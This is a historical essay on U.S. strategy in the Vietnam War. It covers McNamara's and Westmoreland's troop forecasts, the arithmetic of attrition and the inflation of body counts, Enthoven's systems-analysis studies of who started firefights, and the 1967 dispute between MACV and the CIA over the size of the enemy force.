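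Johnson announced the increase on July 28. According to Basha i Novosejt, McNamara had also wanted a tax increase and a call-up of the reserves, but Johnson went ahead without either.

### Ball's dissent

George Ball was the senior official who argued against the whole plan. In October 1964 he sent McNamara, Rusk and Bundy a long memorandum that, according to the Office of the Historian, included working for a political settlement as one of four options. In *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, Ball (1965) told the President on July 1 that nobody could assure him of beating the Viet Cong, or even of bringing them to the conference table on American terms, "no matter how many hundred thousand white foreign (US) troops we deploy".

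Ball argued that the war was both a guerrilla war in jungle terrain and a civil war among Asians. Because the population would not cooperate with a white foreign army or with the Saigon government, the enemy had a great advantage in intelligence. He warned that heavy American casualties would start "a well-nigh irreversible process", because the United States could then no longer stop short of its full objectives without humiliation. He thought humiliation was more likely than achieving those objectives, even after terrible losses. He therefore wanted to compromise before the large units arrived, and he believed that his colleagues had greatly exaggerated the harm a compromise would do. He proposed holding American strength at the 72,000 men already authorized and sharply restricting their role in combat.

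McNamara accepted more of this than his recommendation suggests. He had written in his own draft that troops, once committed, "as a practical matter cannot be removed". He and Ball both expected a long war with rising casualties, but they disagreed about how much harm giving up would do. In a passage reproduced in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online (National Archives Site)*, the department's historians compared Ball with McNaughton, who had weighted the American aims in Vietnam: 70 percent to avoid a humiliating defeat, 20 percent to keep the territory out of Chinese hands and 10 percent to give the South Vietnamese a freer and better life. Ball was willing to accept a certain but limited humiliation at once to avoid a probable and larger one later. By McNaughton's weights, Ball's proposal would give up most of what the war was for.

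Ball offered no figures or timetable, and he relied on judgment as much as McNamara did. But McNamara himself later supported Ball's claim about intelligence, telling Johnson in October 1966 that the Viet Cong's political organization was thriving in most of the country and gave the enemy an "enormous intelligence advantage". Ball had little chance of persuading Johnson in July 1965. McGeorge Bundy told Johnson he would want to "listen hard" to Ball and then reject his proposal.

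### Even odds

By November the new troops had stopped the South Vietnamese collapse. Early that month McNamara sent Johnson a draft memorandum recommending 28 more American battalions and, after a pause, more bombing. He gave even odds that the United States would still face "stagnation at a higher level" in early 1967.

By November 17, 1965, intelligence officers had confirmed six North Vietnamese regiments in the South and considered two more probable. They counted twelve Viet Cong units of regimental size, up from five in July. In the Ia Drang Valley, near the Cambodian border, more than 200 Americans died in several days of fighting, and MACV put the enemy's dead at over 1,200. Given the build-up, Westmoreland calculated that he would add an average of seven battalions a quarter while the enemy added fifteen. He had expected to have 3.2 battalions for every enemy battalion that November,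 but he had 2.8. He forecast that the ratio would fall to 2.1 by December 1966, even with all the planned reinforcements.

McNamara returned to Saigon at the end of November 1965 and raised his recommendation from 28 more battalions to 40, which would put about 400,000 Americans in Vietnam by the end of 1966. He warned that another 200,000 might be necessary in 1967. He forecast that the enemy would grow from 110 battalions to more than 150 during 1966 and that American deaths could reach 1,000 a month. Both figures come from his memorandum of November 30, which RallyPoint's *McNamara warns Johnson that communists are gaining strength in South Vietnam* describes. He wrote that the additional men would not guarantee success, and he still put the odds at about even that early 1967 would bring a military stand-off at a much higher level, with pacification stalled. The planned reinforcement had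 grown by almost half in a month, but the odds had not improved, because he expected Hanoi to match it.

McNamara was more cheerful with reporters. "We have stopped losing the war," he said on leaving Saigon, in remarks quoted by Osnos in *The Morrison Moment and Beyond*. But he then told them that the enemy had more than made up for its heavy losses.

### October 1966 and May 1967

In January 1966 McNamara passed on Westmoreland's estimate that the year's deployments would give the government control of half the population and the allies control of just under half of the critical roads and railroads, up from a third. By October there were 325,000 Americans in the country. After another trip, McNamara reported in his October 14 *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that, compared with two or four years earlier, Saigon controlled "little, if any, more of the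 population", the enemy had cut more highways and closed more railroads, and its regional and guerrilla forces were larger.

McNamara was "a little less pessimistic" because the troops had done better against the big enemy units than he had anticipated. But he saw "no reasonable way to bring the war to an end soon". The enemy appeared to be more than replacing its dead and had settled down to wait until the Americans tired of the war. He thought that sending many more than 470,000 Americans would not break the enemy's morale as long as it believed it could outlast them. He wanted to stop at 470,000, hold the bombing at its existing level, build a barrier against infiltration near the 17th parallel, which divided the two Vietnams, and put far more effort into pacification, though he rated the chances of reviving it as less than even. Admiral Ulysses Grant Sharp, the commander in the Pacific,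 wanted 570,000 men by the end of 1967, and the Joint Chiefs rejected McNamara's ceiling, but he set it anyway in November.

In the spring of 1967 Westmoreland and Sharp requested 200,000 more men, which would have brought the force in South Vietnam to 670,000. Westmoreland said the war could go on for five years without them, but might take three with 100,000 more men and two with all 200,000. Broken down by increment, as Enthoven preferred, the first 100,000 men would save two years and the second 100,000 only one. But these were a commander's estimates, and they assumed that Hanoi would not send more men in response.

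McNaughton drafted McNamara's answer, dated May 19, and Johnson saw it. Someone had typed across the top that the data and "estimates" in it "have not been checked". McNamara recommended at most 30,000 more men. He expected Westmoreland's larger request to force a reserve call-up, add about $10 billion to the defense budget and create irresistible pressure to carry the ground war into Laos, Cambodia and possibly the North. He argued that it "could lead to a major national disaster", while his own course would avoid defeat but not guarantee victory. He also argued against the request on the grounds that, if Westmoreland was right that enemy losses had begun to exceed replacements in March, Westmoreland could keep the initiative with the men he had. The Joint Chiefs wanted the draft withdrawn from consideration. In July McNamara settled in Saigon on a limit of 525,000 troops, and after the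 Tet Offensive his successor's deputy raised it to 549,500.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2, 1965 | The coastal railroad and the major highways should be open by the end of the year | In January 1966 the allies controlled about a third of the critical roads and railroads |
| July 1965 (Westmoreland) | Enemy forces defeated by the end of 1967 at the latest | In spring 1967 Westmoreland spoke of two to five more years |
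| July 20, 1965 | More troops should prevent South Vietnam's defeat | South Vietnam survived until 1975 |
| July 20, 1965 | About 500 American deaths a month by the end of the year | 545 in November |
| July 20, 1965 | Perhaps 275,000 American troops in 1966 | 325,000 by October 1966 |
| July 20, 1965 | The American public will support the plan | By May 1967 McNamara called the war unpopular and increasingly so |
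| November 30, 1965 | American deaths could reach 1,000 a month | About 175 a week, or 760 a month, in spring 1967 |
| November 30, 1965 | Even odds of a stand-off in early 1967, with pacification stalled | The stand-off occurred and pacification stalled |
| October 14, 1966 | A satisfactory end within two years is unlikely | The war was still going on in October 1968 |
| May 19, 1967 | Hanoi will probably not negotiate before the US election of November 1968 | Hanoi agreed to talks in April 1968, but the parties signed no peace until January 1973 |

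McNamara's forecasts of American losses and the enemy's ability to hold out were his most accurate, though some luck was involved. HistoryNet attributes 305 American deaths in just over a month to the Ia Drang fighting alone, so his forecast of 500 would have looked much too high if November had been quieter. His "about even" odds of a stand-off are also hard to grade, because they would have been just as defensible if the stand-off had not happened. A single case cannot show whether he should have said 50 percent or 90.

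The forecasts were wrong mostly about what the troops would accomplish after preventing a defeat. The troops did not open the roads or extend the government's control, and the South Vietnamese did not take over the guerrilla war as McNamara had hoped. In the first quarter of 1967 the enemy was making small attacks at twice the 1966 rate. McNamara had acknowledged in July 1965 that more troops might be necessary, but each new total he gave Johnson also soon proved too low.

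### Recommending increases at poor odds

In 1965 McNamara thought that the alternative to more troops was an early defeat. He preferred a fifty-fifty chance of a stand-off, which left some chance of a negotiated settlement. In the November draft he considered keeping troops at roughly the existing level and accepting a compromise, but rejected this because the result would probably be unstable, hard to defend at home and damaging to American influence in the world. Because he considered losing so harmful, a fifty-fifty chance was enough to justify another increase, and a lower chance would have been too.

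The troops already in Vietnam then made it harder to stop sending more. Ball had predicted this, and McNamara had conceded it before the decision. Each increase raised the number of Americans whose deaths a withdrawal would seem to have wasted, and the enemy's response made the last increase look insufficient. Basha i Novosejt finds that McNamara also saw his job narrowly, as supplying the military means for a strategy that others set, and she writes that he considered leaving in late 1965 as his disagreement with Johnson grew. By the autumn of 1966 he was mainly trying to hold the numbers down. He granted 470,000 troops when Sharp wanted 570,000, and 525,000 when the commanders wanted 670,000. He no longer expected the increases he offered Johnson to win the war, and he offered them partly as a way to refuse larger ones.

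### What the analysts tested

The Pentagon checked some of its assumptions against evidence. Intelligence officers kept counting North Vietnamese units, and McNamara changed his recommendation within weeks when the count rose. A national estimate of July 1966 supported the change, putting the number of men who had come south in September and October 1965 at about 10,000, almost as many as in the previous eight months. Officials also studied how many Americans the South Vietnamese economy could bear. The embassy forecast a dangerous inflationary gap of 44.1 billion piasters, the local currency, for 1967, and Ambassador Lodge proposed a limit on military spending. McNamara told Johnson that inflation would probably force a ceiling of about 470,000 men. Enthoven examined Lodge's figures and found that the differences in spending between deployment plans were small compared with the other uncertainties,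 so the calculation gave only weak support to a ceiling of 470,000.

The military rules of thumb were supported by much less evidence. McNamara set aside the ten-to-one force ratio because the war seemed to be changing, and the Joint Chiefs' group adopted four to one without examining how it would hold up if enemy forces grew. Westmoreland's concept of the war required that Hanoi give up at some level of losses, but nobody had estimated that level. McNamara gave no evidence for his prediction of public support.

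The other forecasts depended on the belief that losing South Vietnam would be a disaster. In an April 1965 interview with the New York Times, summarized in *McNamara in April 1965* (2017), McNamara said that the alternative to fighting was a "Red Asia" under Chinese domination. He conceded that North Vietnam might try to keep its independence from Beijing, as Tito's Yugoslavia had from Moscow, but thought that China would inevitably prevail. He also believed that most American allies privately agreed with him and that domestic politics explained their public statements, so their public disagreement could not count as evidence against his view.

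By his draft of May 1967, McNamara had largely changed his mind. He argued that the United States had already met its original purpose of checking Chinese expansion. If the South did go communist, he expected it to join Hanoi in subverting Laos, Thailand and Cambodia, and he thought nobody could foresee how much of a defeat this would seem by 1970. He reached both views without a study of the question. Communists did take power in Laos and Cambodia in 1975, but not in Thailand, and in 1979 China and Vietnam went to war. In his memoir McNamara listed the questions that the Johnson administration had never answered. According to *Thoughts Engendered by Robert McNamara's In Retrospect*, a CIA review of the book, one was whether the loss of South Vietnam would have threatened American security seriously enough to justify extreme action to prevent it.

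## Body counts and the plan to wear the enemy down

Westmoreland's forecasts assumed that the enemy would give up, or run out of men, at some level of losses. His troops could not invade North Vietnam and usually left the battlefield after a fight, so he had no advancing front line by which to judge the war. His strategy was attrition, which meant killing or capturing enemy fighters faster than the Viet Cong and Hanoi could replace them. After each action, American units reported a body count, the number of enemy dead, and commanders used these counts to measure progress.

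The historian Prados (2021) thinks the closest thing the United States had to an explicit strategy was the Joint Chiefs' study of July 1965, which found no reason why it could not win. General Andrew Goodpaster, who led the study, wanted American units to keep the enemy fighting for long periods, partly to use up its supplies. His planners estimated that a North Vietnamese division needed 12 tons of supplies a day for routine tasks and 100 in heavy combat.

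### The arithmetic of attrition

A simple equation describes the plan:

change in enemy strength = recruitment + infiltration − losses

At the crossover point, the enemy loses more men than it gains, and its force begins to shrink. Losses are the men killed, captured, persuaded to defect or too badly wounded to fight again. Gains come from Viet Cong recruitment in the South and the infiltration of men from the North.

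Soldiers could count the enemy's dead, which made losses look like the easiest of the three to measure, but nobody could count the wounded men the enemy carried away. According to a letter to the President published by the Office of the Historian, MACV's intelligence staff put permanent enemy losses at about 96,000 for 1966 and forecast 110,000 for 1967. The staff assumed 1.2 seriously wounded men for each man killed. The South Vietnamese army's own ratio was about 2.2, but the staff defended its lower figure by arguing that the count of the dead surely included many of the seriously wounded already. Because the staff estimated the wounded from the body count, any error in the count carried over into the estimate.

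Enthoven's Office of Systems Analysis compared enemy losses with replacements in the spring of 1967, when Westmoreland wanted 200,000 more men. The figures appear in *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*. MACV and the intelligence agencies agreed that the enemy could replace 3,265 losses a week indefinitely. The analysts took the losses from January to March 1967, a recent peak, and scaled them up in proportion to the larger American force, which gave 3,696 a week. The enemy would then shrink by 431 men a week. Westmoreland put its total strength at 285,000, so eliminating it at that rate would take nearly 13 years. Without the reinforcements, the same method gave 3,188 losses a week, and the enemy would grow slightly.

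The table below starts from the analysts' result for the full 200,000 men and changes one assumption at a time. The 1966 loss rate is theirs, while the 15 percent error and the 500 extra men are illustrations.

| Assumption | Weekly losses | Weekly replacements | Weekly change in enemy strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses continue at the early 1967 peak | 3,696 | 3,265 | −431 |
| Reported losses are 15 percent too high | 3,214 | 3,265 | +51 |
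| Losses return to the 1966 average | 2,460 | 3,265 | +805 |
| Hanoi sends 500 more men a week | 3,696 | 3,765 | +69 |

If reported losses were even about 13 percent too high, the enemy was growing while the Americans believed it was shrinking. This calculation treats every kind of loss as equally inflated, although guards could count prisoners more reliably than patrols could count the dead. The result is just as sensitive to infiltration. About 2,400 men a week were coming south in early 1967, so Hanoi could have offset the effect of 200,000 more Americans by sending about a fifth more men.

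### The crossover claim

Robert Komer, a White House aide who worked on pacification, suspected around the start of 1967 that the war had reached the crossover point. By late April he was less sure. He told Johnson that he flatly questioned the estimates of enemy strength, especially of Viet Cong recruitment and losses.

Westmoreland was more confident when he met Johnson on April 27. "It appears that last month we reached the crossover point," he said, but he excluded the two northern provinces. North Vietnamese regulars could reach those provinces most easily, so enemy forces might have been shrinking elsewhere but still growing overall.

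Johnson asked, "When we add divisions can't the enemy add divisions?" He also asked where it would all end if the enemy could. Westmoreland answered that the enemy had eight divisions in the South and could deploy twelve, though it would have difficulty supporting that many. He thought the enemy would probably add troops too if the United States sent its next two and a half divisions. He had no answer when Johnson asked at what point the enemy would call for volunteers. He described his existing force as a "meat-grinder" that could kill large numbers of the enemy but do little better than hold its own.

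Minutes after announcing the crossover, Westmoreland conceded that Hanoi would probably respond to an American build-up. If infiltration depends on the number of American troops, a commander cannot find the crossover point by adding troops and holding everything else constant. Westmoreland forecast that the war would last five, three or two more years, depending on the reinforcements, but he did not show how he had allowed for Hanoi's response.

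New infiltration figures came out the same week. The enemy had lost nearly 25,000 men in the first twelve weeks of the year, and by these figures almost 4,000 more than that had arrived from the North, even before counting southern recruits. But those losses averaged about 2,100 a week, well below the rate that Enthoven's analysts used for losses from all causes in the same months. Whether the enemy was losing men faster than it replaced them therefore depended partly on which losses were included. It also depended on which fighters were counted as part of the enemy force, which the CIA and MACV were soon openly disputing.

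In a November 1967 speech quoted by DocsTeach, Westmoreland told journalists in Washington that the enemy had been winning in 1965 but "today he is certainly losing". About ten weeks later, some 70,000 communist troops attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive. Tet did not disprove the crossover claim, because a shrinking army can still launch an offensive. But even if the claim was right, Westmoreland could learn little from it about what the enemy could still do.

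### Enthoven's memoranda of May 1967

According to *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*, Enthoven's staff were surprised and incredulous at Westmoreland's request because they thought MACV understood that it would have to justify any further troops convincingly. The staff's first draft complained mainly that MACV had provided no analysis. Enthoven thought the draft paid too little attention to politics, and on May 1 he took McNamara his own memorandum.

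Enthoven argued that even the ten-year calculation was too optimistic. It assumed that enemy losses would rise in proportion to American strength, but between the first and fourth quarters of 1966 the American force had grown by 23 percent and enemy losses by only 13 percent. It also assumed that the unusually favorable kill ratio of early 1967, the number of enemy killed for each American or allied death, would continue. Above all, the enemy could control its losses by choosing whether to fight. He thought it could probably hold them to about 2,000 a week whatever the Americans did.

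Enthoven suspected that Hanoi was doing this deliberately, keeping its losses low enough to sustain forever but high enough to tempt Washington into sending more men, until the American public rejected the war. He described a race between the growth of a stable South Vietnamese nation and the decline of American support, and argued that sending 200,000 more men would hurt the United States on both counts. Higher casualties and costs would weaken support at home, and South Vietnam's leaders would learn that Americans would take on any burden for them. This part of the memorandum was not based on calculation but on a political judgment much like the one George Ball had made in 1965.

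An accompanying paper estimated the smallest force that could prevent a military disaster. At the end of 1966 the enemy had 151 infantry-type battalions, and the Americans and their foreign allies had 98. Of the 98, 34 were patrolling around bases, 46 were on operations prompted by hard intelligence, and 18 were on operations that the analysts considered predictably unproductive. Since the enemy had won no significant battles, the analysts reasoned that 46 mobile battalions were enough to counter 151, or about one for every three. By this reasoning, the 18 unproductive battalions and the ten due to arrive in 1967 were unnecessary.

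The Joint Chiefs' study group of 1965 had assumed that the allies needed a superiority of four to one, whereas Enthoven's staff derived their ratio from battles. But the enemy's failure to win against 98 battalions does not show that it would have failed against 80. Some of the unproductive battalions may have discouraged attacks, and the staff's calculation ignored whatever the South Vietnamese battalions contributed.

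McNamara needed little persuading. He had doubted since the previous October that more troops would break the enemy's morale, and he had already set McNaughton to work on the paper that became the May 19 draft. The Defense Department's historians wrote that Enthoven's hard data was the kind of support McNamara "understood and appreciated". He asked for more detail on how far the enemy controlled its own casualties, and Enthoven replied on May 4 with a study of how firefights began.

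### Who started the fights

The analysts used detailed accounts of 56 fights in 1966, each involving a platoon or more. S. L. A. Marshall and F. J. West had compiled the accounts with the armed services' support. The analysts published their results that month in the office's Southeast Asia Analysis Report, which went to about 350 recipients around the government. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprinted the whole series.

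| How the fight began | Number of fights |
|---|---|
| The enemy attacked Americans as they landed on the battlefield | 7 |
| The enemy attacked a fixed American perimeter | 17 |
| The enemy ambushed or encircled a moving American unit | 13 |
| A moving American unit met a dug-in enemy, and the main fight surprised its commander | 7 |
| A moving American unit attacked a dug-in enemy whose position and strength its commander knew | 3 |
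| The Americans ambushed a moving enemy unit | 5 |
| Both sides were surprised | 4 |

The analysts judged that the enemy had knowingly chosen to stand and fight in the first five groups, which contain 47 of the 56 fights (84 percent). It had the advantage of surprise in the first four groups, which contain 44 (79 percent). The analysts concluded that the enemy lost men mostly when it was willing to lose them. If its losses became too high, it could avoid battle, fire mortars and rockets from a distance, or turn to small guerrilla actions.

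MACV had already heard this from one of its own generals, William DePuy, who said at a briefing in October 1965 that the more often search-and-destroy operations succeeded, "the less often will the VC stand and fight." In these operations, the standard American tactic of the period, troops went out to find and destroy enemy units. Enthoven told McNamara that MACV admitted the enemy could refuse battle but had not accounted for this when analyzing how many troops it needed.

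The count of 47 depends partly on interpretation. Americans who came upon a bunker and attacked it also chose to fight, and a dug-in unit may have stayed because it had no safe way out. But even without both groups of fights against dug-in positions, the enemy started 37 of the 56 fights, or 66 percent.

The analysts also read commanders' reports on 77 of 186 operations carried out between January and October 1966. These reports recorded 9,458 enemy killed or captured, but most were too vague to show how the losses had occurred. The analysts could determine which side had sought contact for 3,215 of the losses, and the enemy had sought it in 1,982 of those cases, or 62 percent. They set aside another 385 losses that resulted mainly from air strikes, artillery and mines. The 62 percent figure is therefore based on only about a third of the recorded losses, and the pattern in the rest could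 have been different.

Other samples gave similar results. An Army study of battles in late 1965 and early 1966 found that the enemy had started 88 percent of them. An unpublished Systems Analysis study of 165 fights in December 1967 put the figure at 73 percent. In May 1969 the office examined 68 fights from October 1966 to May 1968 that Army historians had described. The enemy had the initiative in 46 of them (68 percent), and those fights accounted for 77 percent of the enemy deaths in the sample and 84 percent of the American deaths.

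None of the detailed accounts came from a random sample, and historians are more likely to write up large and dramatic battles. The 68 fights averaged 7.1 American deaths, compared with 2.2 for all contacts in the military zone around Saigon. The Americans may have held the initiative more often in small patrol clashes. But attrition depended on the big fights, because they killed the most men, and the enemy had started most of them in every sample.

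### Attack rates and deaths

In September 1968, seven months after McNamara left office, the analysts used monthly figures instead of descriptions of individual battles to study who controlled the pace of the war. They reasoned that deaths on both sides should rise and fall with the number of allied operations if the Americans controlled it, and with the number of enemy attacks if the enemy did. They compared the figures from January 1966 to June 1968 using regression, which estimates how much of the variation in one quantity goes along with variation in another.

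Enemy attacks accounted for 84 percent of the month-to-month variation in enemy deaths and 87 percent of the variation in American deaths. The number of large allied operations accounted for almost none of either. In January 1970 the office repeated the comparison for an earlier and a later period. The table counts only allied operations of battalion size or larger that made contact with the enemy.

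| Period | Enemy deaths explained by enemy attacks | American deaths explained by enemy attacks | Enemy deaths explained by allied operations | American deaths explained by allied operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1965 to December 1967 | 55% | 63% | 5% | 2% |
| January 1966 to June 1968 | 84% | 87% | 7% | 10% |
| July 1968 to November 1969 | 77% | 22% | 66% | 63% |

The original study covered the period in the second row, which includes the Tet Offensive and the further attacks of May 1968. Attacks and deaths both jumped in those months, and a few extreme months can make a correlation look much stronger. The first row stops before Tet, and in that period enemy attacks explain only a little over half of the variation in enemy deaths. The results also depended on how allied activity was measured. When the analysts counted the days allied battalions spent on operations, instead of the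 number of operations, allied activity accounted for 39 percent of the variation in enemy deaths. In the military zone that contained most of the Central Highlands, neither side appeared to have the initiative.

The office printed the Army staff's reply in October 1968, and Thayer includes both the reply and the analysts' answer. The Army argued that a side that uses its initiative mainly to avoid combat is only trying to keep a presence on the battlefield, not dominating it. It also objected that the study counted an enemy attack, which was a single fight, the same as a large allied operation, which could last for weeks and involve a dozen fights. The Army thought the fair comparison was between enemy attacks and contacts that the allies had initiated.

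The analysts answered that the Army's idea of initiative suited a conventional war such as the one in Korea. In a long guerrilla war, the enemy needed only to lose men slowly enough to outlast the Americans, so control over casualties was central to its strategy. The analysts had a good case on this point, because MACV's own plan depended on inflicting losses on the enemy. The Army's objection to the measurements is harder to dismiss, because a crude measure of allied activity would correlate weakly with deaths even if allied activity caused many of them.

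The analysts had noticed a gap in their argument. If enemy attacks directly caused most of the enemy's deaths, their equation implied that 206 enemy soldiers died in each large attack and 30 in each small one. But many enemy soldiers died during allied operations. The analysts suggested that in months when the enemy launched more attacks, it was also more willing to stand and fight during these operations. The reporting system also obscured who had started a fight, because it recorded every action inside the area of a large allied operation as initiated by the allies. The regression is therefore consistent with enemy control, but the firefight studies are better evidence for it.

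By the second half of 1968, enemy attacks still correlated with the enemy's own deaths, but they now explained only 22 percent of the variation in American deaths, and allied operations explained much more than before. The analysts thought the Americans had learned better tactics and stopped constantly pursuing the enemy's main units. They also thought that five years of losses, and especially the 1968 offensives, might have made the communist forces less effective. The data cover only seventeen months, but they are some of the best evidence that attrition eventually had an effect. Much of the damage came when the enemy chose to attack the cities.

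### What the counts rewarded

Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, explains why the body count mattered so much to officers in the field. Most held a field command for only six or twelve months. Building roads or winning support for the Saigon government took much longer, but a commander could raise his body count within weeks by sending his men out after the enemy. His superiors evaluated him by that count, even though his own unit supplied it. This is an example of what is now called Goodhart's law.

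Douglas Kinnard, chief of operations analysis at MACV headquarters in 1966 and 1967, overheard a colonel commanding a brigade tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders were not hard to find, implying that the colonel could be replaced. The story appears in Kinnard's obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013).

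An officer under this kind of pressure could send more patrols into dangerous areas, or he could report a higher count. Units counted the same bodies twice or guessed at the number of dead. In a 1970 Army study of military professionalism, junior officers said they were given quotas and told to recount until they had enough.

Units could also count civilians. In "free-fire zones", areas where American troops could shoot without further clearance, everyone killed was officially counted as an enemy fighter. Philip Caputo, a former Marine officer, recalled in his memoir *A Rumor of War* that his men had a rule of thumb: "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC." Since a dead farmer raised the count as much as a dead guerrilla, a commander who wanted a high count had less reason to make his men tell them apart. After American soldiers murdered women and children at My Lai in March 1968, the Army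 at first reported victims as enemy dead.

Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, is the most notorious division-wide case. Major General Julian Ewell, whom Askonas calls a body count enthusiast, commanded the 9th Infantry Division, which reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. An Army inspector general estimated that the operation caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. The ratio of weapons to bodies alone does not prove that most of the dead were civilians, because some guerrillas carried no rifle and survivors often took weapons away. Pacification officials were furious because the operation had undone years of their work. The Army promoted Ewell and gave him a larger command.

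### Kinnard's survey of the generals

Kinnard retired from the Army as a brigadier general and became a political scientist. In 1974 he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, promising them anonymity. About 110 of them (64 percent) replied, according to Jones, a US Army War College fellow who reviewed the resulting book, *The War Managers*. Of those who replied, 61 percent said body counts were "often inflated", and 55 percent called the kill ratio a "misleading device to estimate progress".

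Some added comments. One wrote that many commanders "resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief", meaning their removal from command. Another shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died "on a body-counting mission". Both remarks appear in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*.

The survey measured opinion and could not show how much the counts were inflated. The generals answered after the American withdrawal, when they had reason to blame a measure they associated with McNamara, and more than a third of those Kinnard approached did not reply. But officers in their own commands had produced the counts, so generals who called them inflated were also criticizing themselves. They were more divided about the tactics. HistoryNet reports that 38 percent thought search and destroy was sound, 26 percent thought it had been sound only at first, and 32 percent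 thought it was unsound.

### How wrong the totals were

False reports from individual units do not necessarily make the national total badly wrong. Askonas believes MACV's estimates were probably within 15 or 20 percent of the truth. He points out that artillery and bombing accounted for the largest share of the count, and he thinks officers assessed those deaths more conservatively than infantry patrols did. The Army staff had less confidence in such assessments. In a 1967 exchange with Enthoven's office, it wrote that casualties from bombardments called in by small patrols were hard to assess accurately because a patrol often could not tell how large the enemy force was.

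A roughly correct total could also come from two large errors canceling out. Units counted civilians as enemy dead and reported bodies that did not exist, but they never saw many of the soldiers who died of wounds or under bombs in the jungle. The Pentagon counted about 950,000 communist dead from 1965 to 1974, though some of its officials thought the figure should be reduced by 30 percent. Vietnam's defense ministry has reported about 849,000 military dead from 1955 to 1975, a third of them outside combat. At least 300,000 soldiers are still missing, and the accuracy of the American count depends heavily on how they are counted.

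An error of 15 or 20 percent is larger than the 13 percent that would have reversed the result of the 1967 calculation, so MACV could have been approximately right about enemy deaths and still wrong about the crossover. Askonas thinks the more serious mistakes were to underestimate how many casualties Hanoi would accept and how far it could control its losses. He agrees with Enthoven on the second point. Even a perfectly accurate body count would not have corrected either mistake.

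### MACV or McNamara

MACV was already reporting enemy dead in 1962, but the count became much more important when Westmoreland adopted a strategy of attrition. Daddis's *Planning for a War in Paradise* describes how Westmoreland praised an "unprecedented victory" after the Ia Drang fighting of November 1965, while McNamara was uneasy about the battles.

McNamara nevertheless accepted the measure. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, civilian officials from the Defense and State Departments gave Westmoreland a list of goals for the year that included inflicting losses as fast as the enemy could field men. In his memoir, McNamara defended the body count by arguing that people ought to count what they can, which in a war of attrition includes deaths. Kinnard's disillusionment began with McNamara's demands for quantitative indicators, and one general in Kinnard's survey blamed "the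 incredible interest shown by people like McNamara and Westmoreland".

Westmoreland's headquarters collected more than 180 measures, and according to Askonas he understood the limits of the body count. Responsibility for the count's importance is best divided among Westmoreland, who chose the strategy that made enemy deaths the main sign of progress, McNamara, who approved it and kept asking for figures, and senior Army officers, who made the count a test of their subordinates. McNamara came to doubt the strategy well before Westmoreland did, partly because McNamara's analysts had examined its assumptions.

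Those analysts also measured operations by enemy deaths. In June 1967, in another article that Thayer reprints, Enthoven's office compared large search-and-destroy operations with small patrols that hid near the enemy and called in artillery. The large operations killed or captured 6.7 enemy troops for each man the allies lost, while Australian patrols managed about 14 and Marine reconnaissance patrols 36. The analysts estimated that more small patrols could raise enemy losses by at least 40 percent without increasing allied deaths. The Army staff replied that large operations also disrupted enemy bases and protected pacification, and that attrition was "not conclusive in determining status of progress". It proposed judging operations by their total effect on the enemy, the security of the population and control of the roads.

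## The 1967 dispute over how many enemy fighters there were

In 1967 MACV put the enemy force in South Vietnam at just under 300,000, while many CIA analysts who had studied the question thought it was about 500,000 or more. This estimate of the enemy's units and total strength, called an order of battle, mattered because the Americans were trying to win by attrition. MACV forecast 110,000 permanent enemy losses for 1967, which would be 39 percent of a force of 285,000 but only 22 percent of a force of 500,000. At the weekly decline that Enthoven's analysts had projected, eliminating the larger force would take about 22 years instead of nearly 13.

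An error in the total number of enemy fighters could also distort estimates of the crossover point, which depends on losses and replacements. The Viet Cong replaced dead regulars with guerrillas, so an analyst who missed half the guerrillas also missed many possible replacements. American units included dead militiamen in their body counts, so if MACV left militiamen out of its estimate of enemy strength, it was subtracting their deaths from a total that had never included them.

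### Captured documents

George Carver, who coordinated the CIA's work on Vietnam, thought the figures for regular troops were fairly reliable. The dispute was mainly about the others: guerrillas, who fought in squads and platoons, guarded villages and carried out sabotage; part-time self-defense militia, some of them in a secret branch, who served in the hamlets; and political cadre, who ran the Viet Cong's party and government.

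MACV put the number of "irregulars", meaning guerrillas and militia together, at 112,760. According to Ford, in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, MACV had not changed this seemingly precise figure for over a year and a half. George Allen of the CIA traced it to a "guesstimate" that his own team of military analysts had made in Saigon early in 1962. MACV relied heavily on South Vietnamese sources, along with prisoner interrogations and low-classification documents. Unlike the CIA, it made little use of intercepted enemy radio signals.

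Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who had studied Viet Cong manpower since early 1966, presented his evidence in CIA's *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text* (1967), a memorandum he wrote for the record that November. American troops had begun capturing large numbers of enemy documents in the second half of 1965, and some of these recorded the Viet Cong's strength. In September 1966 Adams used them to argue that MACV should at least double its figure for irregulars. A longer study with 83 footnotes, which he finished late that year, put the number at 250,000 to 300,000. The CIA did not publish it, saying that MACV was about to publish its own study. In January 1967 another CIA study used captured documents and population statistics to reach an estimate of 304,000. Soon afterward, a newly captured document showed that the Viet Cong's own figure for early 1966 was 330,000.

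Adams believed the enemy force totaled about 600,000. His superiors' estimate was lower, but in May 1967 the CIA told the State Department that the total was probably around 500,000 and might be higher. Some of MACV's own intelligence officers agreed. An unpublished MACV study had found 198,000 irregulars, and Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran MACV's order-of-battle section, privately told Allen in July that he shared the 500,000 estimate.

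### The ceiling

Hawkins also told Allen that "our hands are tied", because the command required a total below 300,000. The following month General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, wrote to Washington that adding the militia would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000. MACV had been giving the press a figure of about 299,000. "We have been projecting an image of success," Abrams wrote, and he feared that reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion". He wanted the estimate to omit the militia.

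Abrams's figures show that by then MACV and the CIA disagreed mainly about whether to include the militia in the total. MACV's own officers had estimated that there were about 120,000 militia, and adding them brought MACV's total much closer to the CIA's.

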